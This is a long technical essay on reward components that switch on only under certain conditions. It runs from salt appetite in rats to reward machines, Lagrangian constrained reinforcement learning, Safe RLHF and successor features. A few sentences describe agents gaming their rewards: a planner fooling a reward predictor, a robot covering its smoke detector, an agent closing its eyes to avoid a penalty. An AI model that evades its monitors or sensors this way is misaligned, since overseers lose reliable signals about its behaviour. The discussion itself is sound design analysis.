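Not every animal comes to prefer salt when its body registers a shortage of sodium. Yu, Rogers and Morris (1997), in *Absence of a salt (NaCl) preference or appetite*, offered sodium-depleted and normal kittens two bowls of food, one of them very low in sodium. The depleted kittens had high aldosterone in their blood, so their bodies were registering the shortage, but they did not prefer food with 2 grams of sodium per kilogram to food with 0.1 grams. Both groups avoided food with 10 grams per kilogram, so they could evidently detect salt at that level.

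A plausible evolutionary explanation is that carnivores get sodium from their prey, so a separate appetite for it would have helped them little. Most plants contain little sodium, and *Sex Differences in Salt Appetite*, a 2023 review, notes that wild animals, mostly herbivores, take large risks to reach salt. This remains a hypothesis, and the kitten experiment tested only one carnivorous species. Rats also have the appetite, although they are omnivores, which according to Rowland usually get enough sodium from a mixed diet. Selection may have favoured the appetite in rats because of occasional severe shortages, or they may have inherited it from ancestors with a different diet.

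Rats can correct a deficiency of thiamine (vitamin B1) without having a specific appetite for it. In the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues studied rats that had become ill on food without thiamine. The rats eagerly switched to new food, even when the experimenters had added thiamine only to the old food. They treated the old food much as rats treat food that tastes bad, and kept avoiding it after they had recovered. Rats apparently have no innate way of recognising thiamine. They learn to associate a food with feeling ill and try others until they feel better.

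This method can deal with many deficiencies and poisons, including ones that no ancestor met. But the animal has to become ill first, and it may blame the wrong food. Byrnes retells a story about Dickinson, who ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The wine was more likely to have made him sick, but when he set out to buy more watermelon the next day, he felt nauseous when he saw it and gagged when he tasted it.

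Learning from illness also has innate parts. It links a taste to sickness that comes hours later, and few other kinds of learning work over such a long delay. A delivery robot that learned only from broken motors would need a similar built-in way to link a breakdown to something that happened hours earlier.

The three cases suggest when a specific component is worth having. Sodium has a fairly reliable taste, a severe shortage can kill, and the remedy is always the same substance, so an innate appetite lets the animal avoid a dangerous period of trial and error. Such a component has little use if normal behaviour already meets the need, which may be why kittens lack one. General learning works better when there are many possible deficiencies with no recognisable taste, provided the animal survives long enough to try other foods. This would explain the rat's response to thiamine, but none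 of these experiments shows that the differences evolved for these reasons.

For the delivery robot, water is like sodium for rats if the designer has a reliable sensor for it and one contact can destroy the motor. If damage builds up slowly and could come from water, grit, salt or heat, a general penalty for wear may work better than a separate component for each.

### Eating too much salt

A ready-made appetite can make an animal take in more than it needs. Rowland describes an experiment by Jalowiec in which rats ate a low-sodium diet for six days and then received the diuretic. By the end they were short of about 2 milliequivalents of sodium, but they drank enough salt solution to take in 3.5. Mice in a similar experiment took in more sodium than they had lost, by about 50 per cent when the solution was weak and 100 per cent when it was strong.

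The excess depends on how animals get the salt. Rats drank 3 to 4 milliequivalents of freely available solution but took only about 1.7 or 1.8 when they had to work for it. Mice that got their salt from a gel took about half as much as those that drank a concentrated solution. Rats that lost sodium slowly on a low-sodium diet, without the diuretic, did not overshoot either. Rowland therefore suggests that future studies of how the appetite stops should use more natural conditions. The appetite may work well enough where salt is scarce or hard to get, and overshoot when salt solution is freely available.

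Repeated salt depletion can also have lasting effects. In some studies, rats drank even more salt after several rounds of depletion, and neurons in the nucleus accumbens grew more branches. Physiologists call such an increase sensitisation. Restoring the original conditions may therefore not fully restore the original behaviour, and a designer who tests an activated component only once would miss this effect. Robinson and Berridge connect their result with addiction. They argue that if a change in brain state can make a disgusting cue attractive, it could make a cue for a pleasant drug far more attractive. Their rats took no drugs, so this is an extrapolation.

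### Byrnes's proposal for AI

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes asks how genes could make a rat want something it has only ever hated. A rat learns much of what it knows about its surroundings. Its genes cannot contain a rule about a lever, because the pattern of neurons that will represent the lever isn't fixed until the rat learns about it.

Byrnes's favoured answer has three steps. First, a separate part of the brain receives signals from the taste buds and learns to predict the taste of salt from the patterns of activity elsewhere in the brain that tend to precede it. Second, the same patterns recur when the rat sees the lever or imagines salt, so the predictor responds before any salt arrives. Third, an innate circuit issues a reward if the predictor responds while the body is short of sodium. This circuit doesn't have to identify the lever because it relies on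 the predictor's output.

An AI counterpart would have a module that learns to recognise when the agent is evaluating a certain outcome, and a reward function that uses the module's output. Suppose the delivery robot has driven through harmless puddles, and a predictor has learned from its water sensor which plans lead to contact with water. The designer has added a rule that each predicted contact counts −5 once the motor's seal fails. The wet route then scores below the dry one as soon as the robot evaluates it. The robot changes route before it touches the water, whereas the robot with a coefficient that started at 0 needed six damaging trips before changing route.

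That advantage depends on the designer having already chosen −5, because Byrnes's mechanism can only apply a known value at the right moment. The predictor also needs earlier experience, just as the rats needed their training with the lever.

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, objected that existing methods could solve the rat's problem. If an agent can predict the results of its actions and run its reward function on imagined situations, it can work out that the lever leads to salt and that salt is now good. Byrnes accepted this for programs like the board-game player AlphaZero, which has the true scoring rules. The objection does not hold for MuZero, a later program that must estimate rewards from those it received in the past. Byrnes doubts that a brain can run its real reward system on imagined events, because that system involves hormones and millions of neurons. But a robot's reward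 function is often a short formula, which the robot can apply to an imagined trip without a separate module. The module is more useful when the agent's internal model has no labelled entry for the outcome the designer cares about.

Another commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that rewarding the thought of salt would reinforce whatever the rat did next. Byrnes revised the proposal to reward changes in the rat's expectation of salt. If the expectation rises from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.8, the rat receives 0.3 and then 0.5. If it then drops the idea, it loses 0.8, so merely imagining salt earns no net reward. Byrnes later decided this account was probably wrong for the lever experiment, though it might hold elsewhere.

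The planning part of the system might also learn to fool the predictor. Byrnes replied that the predictor can learn from each false alarm, but he has since accepted that the planner might still succeed. He now labels the whole post as deprecated because of its mistakes. His 2024 essay keeps the central idea of an innate circuit that responds differently to the same prediction of salt, but presents it as his best guess. In *Reward Function Design*, a later overview, he still argues that rewards should sometimes depend on what an agent is thinking. For example, if a reward function penalised only the sight of a spider, an agent could avoid the penalty by closing its eyes.

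Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the claim that the genes had installed a goal. He argued that natural selection favoured whatever spread the rats' genes, but produced complicated machinery that contains no concept of spreading genes. On this view, salt hunger is not evidence that an optimisation process gives an agent the goal it was optimising for. Byrnes answered that he meant a different comparison, in which programmers write the reward circuits by hand and a learning system develops under the circuits' influence.

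Byrnes's comparison fits dormant components better, because a designer writes those directly. But it leaves out how the rat's circuit got the right settings. If the appetite evolved because it helped animals survive shortages, then selection could set its strength only because the rat's ancestors had already faced shortages. The appetite therefore prepares a rat for conditions it has never experienced only if its ancestors experienced them.

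## Rewards switched on by an explicit rule

Rats evolved a circuit that makes salt attractive when they are short of it. An engineer who can specify the triggering condition in advance can write such a rule directly, using either of two well-developed methods. A reward machine switches from one reward function to another when a specified event occurs. Constrained reinforcement learning penalises a cost and raises the penalty while the cost exceeds a limit.

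### Reward machines

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to its input. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches a reward function to each state of such a machine. The definition has five parts: a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set F of final states (empty if the task never ends), a function δᵤ that gives the next state from the current state and the latest events, and a function δᵣ that gives the reward function for each state. A separate labelling function checks every step for events on a list written by the designer.

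Their introductory example is a robot that brings coffee to an office. In the reward machine's first state, nothing earns a reward. Picking up coffee moves the machine to its second state, where reaching the office earns a reward. The same step into the office is therefore rewarded only if the robot has already picked up coffee.

A machine is useful when the measured quantity is always present but should count only after some event. For example, the warehouse robot works inside the building every day, which is harmless until the building is on fire. Its machine could have two states, "normal" and "fire". In the normal state, the robot earns 1 for each parcel. The event "fire detected" moves the machine to the fire state, where the robot also loses 1 for every step inside. The event "all clear" moves the machine back. The robot's penalty for touching fire doesn't need a machine, because there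 is no fire to touch on a normal day.

If the robot handles a parcel every 20 steps and γ is 0.99, staying at work in the normal state is worth about 5. In the fire state, staying inside forever is worth about −95, while leaving by a 30-step route is worth about −26. The robot therefore does best to leave, even though parcels are worth as much as before.

The policy needs the machine's state as an input because the best action in the same corridor depends on that state. A robot trained in both states can then change its behaviour on the next step without further training. Bailey's Ents could not do this because their shared policy did not take the coefficients as an input.

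Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine amounts to a single reward function over the combined states of the environment and the machine. In that sense, the warehouse robot's reward function is fixed. Its coefficient for time inside is 0 in the normal state and −1 in the fire state, and the designer has to choose both numbers before any fire.

A finite number of states also limits what the machine can keep track of. It could count the delivery robot's first six damaging trips and then switch on a penalty, but it could not keep lowering a coefficient with every further trip, because that would take an unlimited number of states.

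### Naming the event and detecting it

The listed events are those "that the agent can detect", in the words of Toro Icarte and colleagues. The machine has no fire state if nobody thought of fire, and if the smoke detector fails, the machine stays in the normal state during a fire.

False alarms can be just as troublesome, because the machine stays in its new state after the alarm stops. If the detector gives a false alarm once in 10,000 steps on average and there is no all-clear event, there is a 63 per cent chance that a false alarm will have sent the robot out of the building within 10,000 steps. The designer could add two states so that only three alarms in a row count as a fire. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row starting at any given step is one in a trillion, but the robot's response to a real fire is delayed by two steps. The extra states would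 not help if the errors had a shared cause, such as dust on the sensor, which could produce a hundred false alarms in a row.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) covers learning a reward machine when the event labels contain errors, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also covers running one with such errors. Both start from a given set of events, so they address faulty detection rather than events that nobody specified. Even with a perfect detector, a robot that gets more reward in the normal state has a reason to cover the smoke detector.

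### Several machines at once

A cautious designer would want a separate reward machine for each hazard. Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) run one machine for each objective side by side in *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The combined state lists the state of every machine, and the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. Because the designer does not have to add these numbers up, the agent can learn the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

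The test environment, ButtonWorld, is a grid of 25 cells with two buttons, A and B. One objective rewards the sequence A, B, B and the other rewards B, A, A. Pressing B therefore earns nothing until the right presses have come before it. Depending on the version, completing a sequence ends the task, earns a reward only once, or earns a reward every time.

The experiments compared a standard learning algorithm with one that also used counterfactual experience. After each real step, the second algorithm computes the reward that the same step would have earned in every other state of the machine, and learns from all of these rewards. It can do this because the machine's rules are known. In the warehouse, this method would let the robot learn the way out on ordinary days, by treating each step as if the alarm had sounded. The robot would not learn about smoke or blocked doors, because they don't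 occur on ordinary days.

In the simplest versions, both algorithms found the full Pareto front, but the one with counterfactual experience needed fewer steps. When one sequence was rewarded once and the other every time, the standard algorithm found only a couple of the best policies, while the one with counterfactual experience found them all. When both sequences were rewarded every time, the standard algorithm missed the policies at the two extremes and in the exact middle. The extra learning took more computing time, about 7.5 minutes instead of 3 in that last version. When Aronis and colleagues tested the learned policies in episodes of 200 steps, counterfactual experience did better on average usefulness across different preferences but worse on their other two measures.

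Combining machines multiplies their state counts. In ButtonWorld, the combined machines had between 9 and 16 states, and removing impossible combinations left between 5 and 10. Some combinations were impossible because one machine required the last press to have been A while the other required B. Hazards rarely exclude each other this way; a building can burn and flood on the same day. Ten independent two-state machines would have 1,024 combined states, none of them impossible. ButtonWorld also had perfect labels, so its results don't show how well the combined machines work with faulty detectors.

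### A limit and a price

A reward machine requires the designer to know how large the penalty should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states how much of something is acceptable. The agent maximises its expected total reward on condition that the expected total cost, measured separately, does not exceed a limit. The usual method turns this into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

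L = reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The number λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent trains to raise L, and after each round of training an update adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (cost − limit))

The term λ × limit is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The remaining term is an ordinary reward component, with the cost as its measured quantity and −λ as its coefficient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

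For the delivery robot, the cost is water contacts per day, with a limit of 5 and a step of 0.1. In ordinary weather, puddles cause 3 contacts a day. Starting from λ = 0, the update gives 0 + 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2, which the rule replaces with 0, so the water component stays at zero. Then a drain blocks and contacts rise to 9 a day. After the first day, λ becomes 0 + 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4, and if the robot does not change its behaviour, λ becomes 0.8 after the second.

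λ can leave zero without help because the update uses the cost itself, not the cost multiplied by λ. The robot counts its water contacts whether or not they affect its reward, whereas RULE looks only at the reward a component has earned.

The floor at zero keeps a long quiet period from slowing the response. Without it, λ would fall by 0.2 on each ordinary day and reach −20 after 100 days. While λ was negative, the robot would earn a reward for driving through puddles, and once the drain blocked, λ would need 50 days at 9 contacts a day to return to zero.

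The designer must know in advance that water is harmful, because λ can only penalise, and must measure contact with it from the start. Choosing the limit also takes judgement, although a mechanic may find it easier to say how many contacts a motor can stand than how many parcels a contact is worth. If a single contact destroys the motor, a limit of 5 is useless, and even a limit of 0 would not prevent the first contact, because λ rises only afterwards.

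### When the penalty switches off again

Once learning has settled on the best policy within the limit, the following holds:

λ × (cost − limit) = 0

This condition is called complementary slackness. At least one of the two factors must be zero, so either there is no penalty or the cost is exactly at the limit. Before the drain blocked, the product was 0 × (3 − 5) = 0. Suppose after it blocked, a penalty of 1 per contact is just enough to bring the robot down to 5 contacts a day. The product is then 1 × (5 − 5) = 0.

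While the cost is below the limit, every update lowers λ, so it cannot stay positive. If somebody clears the drain and contacts drop to 3 or fewer, λ falls from 1 to 0 in at most five days. Unlike the fixed penalty of −5, the component then returns to zero, and the robot stops giving up deliveries to avoid harmless puddles.

### Delay and overshoot

The penalty comes only after the cost has risen, and the policy needs time to respond. Suppose training takes two days to adjust the policy, so the number of contacts each day is 9 minus 4 times the value of λ two days earlier.

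| Day after the drain blocks | λ during the day | Water contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 1.52 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.26 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 4.8 |
| 14 | 0.89 | 6.0 |

In the first five days, the robot makes about 15 contacts more than the limit allows. Meanwhile, λ rises past the required value of 1 because the robot has not yet responded to the earlier increases. The robot then avoids more water than it has to, λ falls too far, and contacts rise above the limit again. The swings die away here, but with a step of 0.2 they would never settle. If the policy responded immediately, contacts would fall towards 5 without overshooting.

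*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains the swings with the same kind of equations that describe a weight on a spring. Its remedy is a PID controller, a tool from control engineering. The ordinary update builds λ from the sum of past violations. The controller adds a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. In the example, contacts rise by 6 on the first day, so a rate term with a factor of 0.1 would add 0.6 and bring λ to 1 after one day instead of 0.4.

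The sum of past violations also causes problems when a policy starts far above a tight limit, because the sum grows very quickly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average, so old violations gradually lose their influence.

### Safe RLHF

An early large test of an adjustable λ used language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained one model to predict a reward for helpfulness and another to predict a cost for harm, which was positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a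 small language model, to maximise the reward while adjusting λ to keep the average cost under a limit.

After three rounds, the share of answers to the evaluation questions that human raters judged harmful had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. On the Elo scale, which converts pairwise comparisons into scores, the raters put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

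Not all of these gains come from λ, because each round also added new human judgements, and from the second round on, researchers searched for questions that still produced harmful answers. The comparison with fixed penalties is more informative. Dai and colleagues tried seven, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high ones improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable λ. The judge was GPT-4, another language model.

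The limit applies to the average cost across answers, so it is a poor safeguard against rare, severe harm. In the later rounds the limit was −3, well on the harmless side, but 99 answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 50 would still satisfy it, because their average is −3.46.

The harm component was also never dormant, since λ started at 0.5 or 1. This was fortunate, because Dai and colleagues updated λ on a logarithmic scale:

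ln λ ← ln λ + step × λ × (cost − limit)

In the logarithmic version, the violation is multiplied by λ, which again makes it hard for λ to rise from near zero. If the cost stays 1 above the limit and the step is 0.04, λ needs about 25,000 updates to rise from 0.001 to 1, compared with 25 for the ordinary update. λ cannot start at exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. A designer who wants a dormant penalty should check which version the software uses.

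### Work on λ since 2025

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same mechanism to language models that also take images. Other papers change the constraint or drop the adjustable multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights.

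In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the ordinary update, a PID update and the best fixed λ on eight simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently the best, and the ranking could change with the cost limit even within one task. In a task where a robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 10, the average cost was 9.1 under the ordinary update and 27.5 under the PID update. In a task where the robot must move in a circle, both updates stayed within the limit of 25, and the PID update earned more reward.

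Spoor and colleagues set the PID term for rising costs to zero, so their results do not show how well that term handles a sudden change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) takes the control approach to λ further, with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It reports smaller swings during training than with earlier methods, but all its tests were in simulation.

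### An unfamiliar task and a frozen policy

In all these training methods, λ affects behaviour only by changing what the policy learns, so it has no effect on a frozen policy. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply λ directly to the choice of action. Their agent has fixed weights but takes its recent history as input, and a separate part of the network predicts each action's immediate cost. Their method, A-Lag, multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, λ = 1 cuts the probability of the first from 50 to 27 per cent, and λ = 3 cuts it to 5 per cent.

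λ starts at zero on every new task, and the agent updates it after each episode from the cost it has actually incurred. The five test environments had goals and obstacles in unfamiliar places or speed limits that the agent had to discover. On the training tasks, λ typically peaked within three episodes in four of the environments and around the tenth in the other, at between a quarter and a half of its maximum, and then slowly declined. This is roughly the course a dormant penalty should take when it meets a new problem, although the first episode always runs without any penalty.

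In all five environments, the agent exceeded its limit less often with an adjustable λ than with λ held at zero. Its average excess over the limit, counting episodes without a violation as zero, also fell in four of them. In the fifth, where a simulated four-legged robot had to stay under a hidden speed limit, violations fell from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent of episodes, but the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger. Kwon and colleagues note that the agent predicts the excess only for the next step, so it can choose an action that looks safe but leads to violations later.

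The agent had also encountered the same kinds of hazard in training, so it had learned to predict their cost. With a new kind of hazard, λ would still rise as long as the agent could measure the damage. But if the agent predicted the same cost for every action, the factor exp(−λ × predicted cost) would be the same for all of them and cancel out, so its behaviour would not change.

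## Learning about an objective before it counts

The agent that Kwon and colleagues tested could respond to a rising λ without further training because it had already learned to predict the cost of each action. More generally, an agent that separately predicts each measured quantity in its reward, including those with a coefficient of zero, can act on a new coefficient as soon as it receives one.

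### A reward with several entries

If one of Bailey's Ents eats a unit of food and picks up three vitamins while food has a coefficient of 1 and vitamins have a coefficient of 0, its reward is 1, the same as for the food alone. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives the measured quantities as a list, or vector, r, here (1, 3). The coefficients, or weights, form a second vector, w, here (1, 0), and the ordinary reward is the weighted sum of the quantities, w · r. Each quantity is an objective, even while its weight is zero. A policy's long-run result is also a vector, with an expected total for each quantity.

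Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that vector rewards make an agent more adaptable. An agent that has only observed a single number as its reward has no basis for changing its behaviour when the reward function changes. An agent with a vector reward can follow the best policy for its current weights while learning policies for other weights it may need later. If the weights change, it already has a suitable policy or something close to one.

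Vamplew and colleagues give an example of an objective that was specified in advance but has never affected a decision. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises it as an animal, but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage or lost production. They want the system to detect that it has not learned the right trade-off, and to ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there may be no time for either, and people can only review the decision afterwards.

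### Scoring old policies with new weights

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show how an agent can reuse what it has learned when the weights change. Let φ (phi) be the vector of measured quantities at a step. For a given policy, the successor features ψ (psi) are the discounted totals the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

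ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Because the reward at each step is w · φ, the expected total reward is

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

The weights enter only in this last multiplication. The agent can learn ψ with the usual methods for predicting reward, treating each measured quantity in turn as if it were the reward. It can therefore learn how much of a quantity a policy will collect even when that quantity's weight is zero.

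Suppose an agent has two policies. On average, policy A collects 10 units of food and 1 vitamin, and policy B collects 4 units of food and 8 vitamins.

| Policy | Food | Vitamins | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9.2 |

While vitamins have a weight of zero, policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 4. If the weights change to 0.3 for food and 1 for vitamins, A scores 4 and B scores 9.2. The agent can switch to B immediately because it only has to multiply and add numbers it already has. With the food weight at 0.3, B is the better policy once the vitamin weight exceeds about 0.26.

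The agent can also combine its policies, a method that Barreto and colleagues call generalised policy improvement. In each state, it scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

chosen action = the a that maximises maxᵢ w · ψᵢ(s, a)

Here ψᵢ belongs to the i-th stored policy. Suppose the agent crosses a meadow and then an orchard. Policy A collects (4, 0) units of food and vitamins in the meadow and (6, 1) in the orchard, while policy B collects (2, 8) and (2, 0). With weights (0.3, 1) and no discounting, the agent starts with B, because B would score 9.2 over both areas and A only 4. In the orchard, A is worth 2.8 and B only 0.6, so the agent switches to A. It collects 8 units of food and 9 of vitamins in total, for a score of 11.4, which is higher than the score of either policy alone.

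If the estimates are exact, the combined policy is never worse than the best stored one. If the estimates are off by up to ε, the policy falls short of that by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 200ε, so errors of 0.05 could leave the policy up to 10 points short, which is more than B's score. The guarantee is therefore weak when the agent looks far ahead, although the actual loss may be much smaller. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that the listed features do not fully capture.

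The method assumes that the agent has already learned a policy like B. An agent trained only with weights (1, 0) would have learned A and had no reason to learn B. It could still use its predictions for A to pick up vitamins a step or two off its usual path, but it would not know how to spend a whole day gathering them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) connects this problem to multi-objective learning, where researchers look for a convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights.

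Successor features shorten the delay between a change in weights and a change in behaviour, but they don't determine the new weights. Barreto and colleagues note that an agent can estimate these by linear regression on the rewards it receives in a new task. But a dormant component earns no reward, so the agent would estimate its weight as zero, and the designer would still need outside evidence to change it.

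### Vitamins that never appeared in training

The example works because vitamins were present during training, although they were worthless then. Without them, the totals would be (10, 0) for policy A and (4, 0) for policy B. With weights (0.3, 1), A would score 3 and B would score 1.2, and no vitamin weight could change the order because it would multiply zero in both cases. The agent would choose A, even if B's usual route led through the place where vitamins were about to appear.

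Learning in advance therefore helps when a component's weight is zero, but not when the phenomenon it measures is absent from the environment. Barreto and colleagues suggest that a weight can also represent whether something is available. This makes sense when a shop runs out of a product the agent already knows how to find, but an agent that has never encountered a phenomenon has no predictions about it to reuse.

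A designer could put vitamins into some of the training runs with their weight set to zero, so that the agent learns where they are and how to collect them. But the designer would have to guess where vitamins will appear and how they will behave, and the agent's predictions would be only as good as those guesses. By contrast, ordinary puddles let the delivery robot learn which streets bring it into contact with water before water does any damage. Its predictions would help in a small flood but could be badly wrong in one that covers streets where it has never seen a puddle.

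### The case for a single number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a reward expressed as a single number is sufficient to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. It argues that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and it regards multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases that a general solution would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry.

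Defenders of a single number have a stronger reply, which is that the designer could include the vitamin count and the current weights in the agent's observations and still use one number as the reward. An agent trained through many changes of weights would then learn to behave differently under each setting. It might also learn where to find vitamins while they earned no reward, because this would increase its reward later, just as the best reward function in Singh's experiment led the agent to practise opening boxes before they contained food.

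This reply seems right about what an agent could learn in principle, but the vector lets it learn more from each experience. A trip that brings in 2 units of food and 1 vitamin is worth 2 with weights (1, 0), 1.6 with (0.3, 1) and 1 with (0, 1). An agent that receives the vector can calculate all three, while one that receives only the number for the current weights has to experience each setting to learn about it. An agent whose vitamin weight has always been zero has never had a reason to learn about vitamins.

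Vamplew and colleagues also object that a weighted sum cannot express every preference. Suppose a third policy, D, collects 6 units of food and 4 vitamins. An owner who insists on at least 5 units of food and 3 vitamins every day would have to choose D, since A brings too few vitamins and B too little food. But for any weights that are not negative, A or B scores higher than D. Alternating between A and B at random gives an average of 7 units of food and 4.5 vitamins, which is better than D on both, but each day would still fail one of the two requirements. To express such a requirement, a dormant component would need a threshold in the quantity it measures rather than a different weight.

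### A minecart with changing prices

In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli introduced the problem of the weights on objectives changing while an agent is learning. They stored old policies and, after each change, resumed learning from the one that scored best under the new weights. Their method used tables of values, which become impractical when an agent has to learn from images. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) adapted the problem to neural networks.

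Their main test was a simulated minecart that digs two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at its base. The agent sees the scene as an image and receives a vector with the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used. The weights stand for prices. Seven different policies can be best depending on the prices, including one that collects nothing because fuel costs too much.

Abels and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, 10 times each. In one, the weights jumped to random new values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved gradually towards a random target over 10 episodes and then towards another. The researchers measured regret, the difference between what the best policy for the current weights would have earned in an episode and what the agent earned.

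The simplest agent trained one network on the current weights only. A second method kept a separate network for each useful policy. Abels and colleagues proposed the conditioned network, which takes the weights as an input and predicts a separate total reward for each objective. It learns from each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with earlier weights, so it doesn't forget old policies.

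They also tried a second memory that keeps episodes with widely varying results, because an ordinary memory fills up with recent episodes. After a long period of high prices for one ore, an ordinary memory may contain hardly any examples of digging the other.

| Method | Rare jumps, whole run | Rare jumps, last 250,000 steps | Gradual changes, whole run | Gradual changes, last 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
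| Current weights only | 0.324 | 0.275 | 0.398 | 0.258 |
| Separate networks | 0.255 | 0.139 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| Separate networks, varied memory | 0.191 | 0.063 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.069 |
| Conditioned network, varied memory | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.064 |

When the weights rarely changed, the varied memory reduced the conditioned network's regret by about 29 per cent over the whole run. When the weights changed gradually, the varied memory made little difference because recent episodes were already varied enough. The separate networks did well after rare jumps but failed under gradual change, because none had enough time to learn any one setting properly.

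Abels and colleagues tested two networks that both took the weights as an input and trained on randomly chosen past weights. One predicted a vector, with a separate value for each objective, and the other predicted a single total. With gradual weight changes and the ordinary memory, regret (lower is better) was 0.278 for the vector and 0.435 for the single total. With rare jumps, it was 0.288 for the vector and 0.338 for the single total. Both networks could recalculate old rewards under different weights, so the comparison concerns only what they predicted. It suggests that separate predictions make learning easier than a single total does, at least in this game.

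The experiment is less encouraging for a component that has been dormant from the start. The conditioned network is trained only on weights that have already occurred, so if the vitamin weight has always been zero, the network has never been trained on any other value. A designer could use the stored vectors to train it on hypothetical weights too. Abels and colleagues avoid training a full set of policies in advance because they judge an agent by its performance throughout its life, and this training takes time away from the objectives that count now. That makes sense when prices change every few days, but it may not when a rare flood can destroy the robot.

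### Choosing the objectives after training

With successor features, the designer must list the measured quantities before training. A newer method, the forward-backward representation, doesn't require this list. The agent first explores without any reward and learns how often each policy in a large family will visit each situation, with later visits discounted. Once given a reward function, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each situation by the reward there and adds up the results.

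There are usually too many situations to list, so the agent learns a compressed version. A short vector z identifies each policy, and another vector, B(s, a), describes each combination of state and action. For a new reward function r, the agent uses the policy with

z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the training data

If the compression loses nothing, this policy is optimal for any reward function. In practice, as *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) points out, its quality depends on the length of the vectors and on learning errors, including those from too little data.

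If vitamins never appeared in training, a reward for them is zero for every entry in the training data, so the formula gives a z of all zeros. The agent scores each action by multiplying a learned vector by z, so every action scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. The agent therefore still needs relevant experience, even without a list of objectives.

In *From Reward-Free Pretraining to Pareto Fronts*, Azmani, Nowé and Rădulescu (2026) use this method for what they call late binding, in which the agent learns about the environment first and people choose the objectives when they need a decision. To recover the Pareto front for those objectives, they collect candidate values of z from situations the agent has visited. For each set of weights, they run candidate policies in the environment, pick the one with the highest score and record its results. They then discard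 every result that another dominates. They do not train the network further during this search.

Their main test was Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid in which a submarine can reach ten treasures, with the more valuable ones generally further away. The objectives are the value of the treasure and the time taken. After the agent had explored for a million steps without reward, Azmani and colleagues froze it and tested it on three versions of the game, two with the same map but different treasure values and one with a mirrored map. With 121 sets of weights, the agent recovered on average 94, 100 and 98 per cent of the front over five runs. With 41 sets, the figures were 84, 100 and 82 per cent, so some of the misses came from the search over weights rather than from what the agent had learned.

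In a second game, the agent walks down a branching tree to a fruit with six nutrients. After training, Azmani and colleagues chose pairs of nutrients and searched for the Pareto front of each pair. They recovered 7 of 7 points on the front for protein and carbohydrates, 5 of 5 for minerals and water, and 8 of 10 for fats and vitamins. Each figure comes from a single run.

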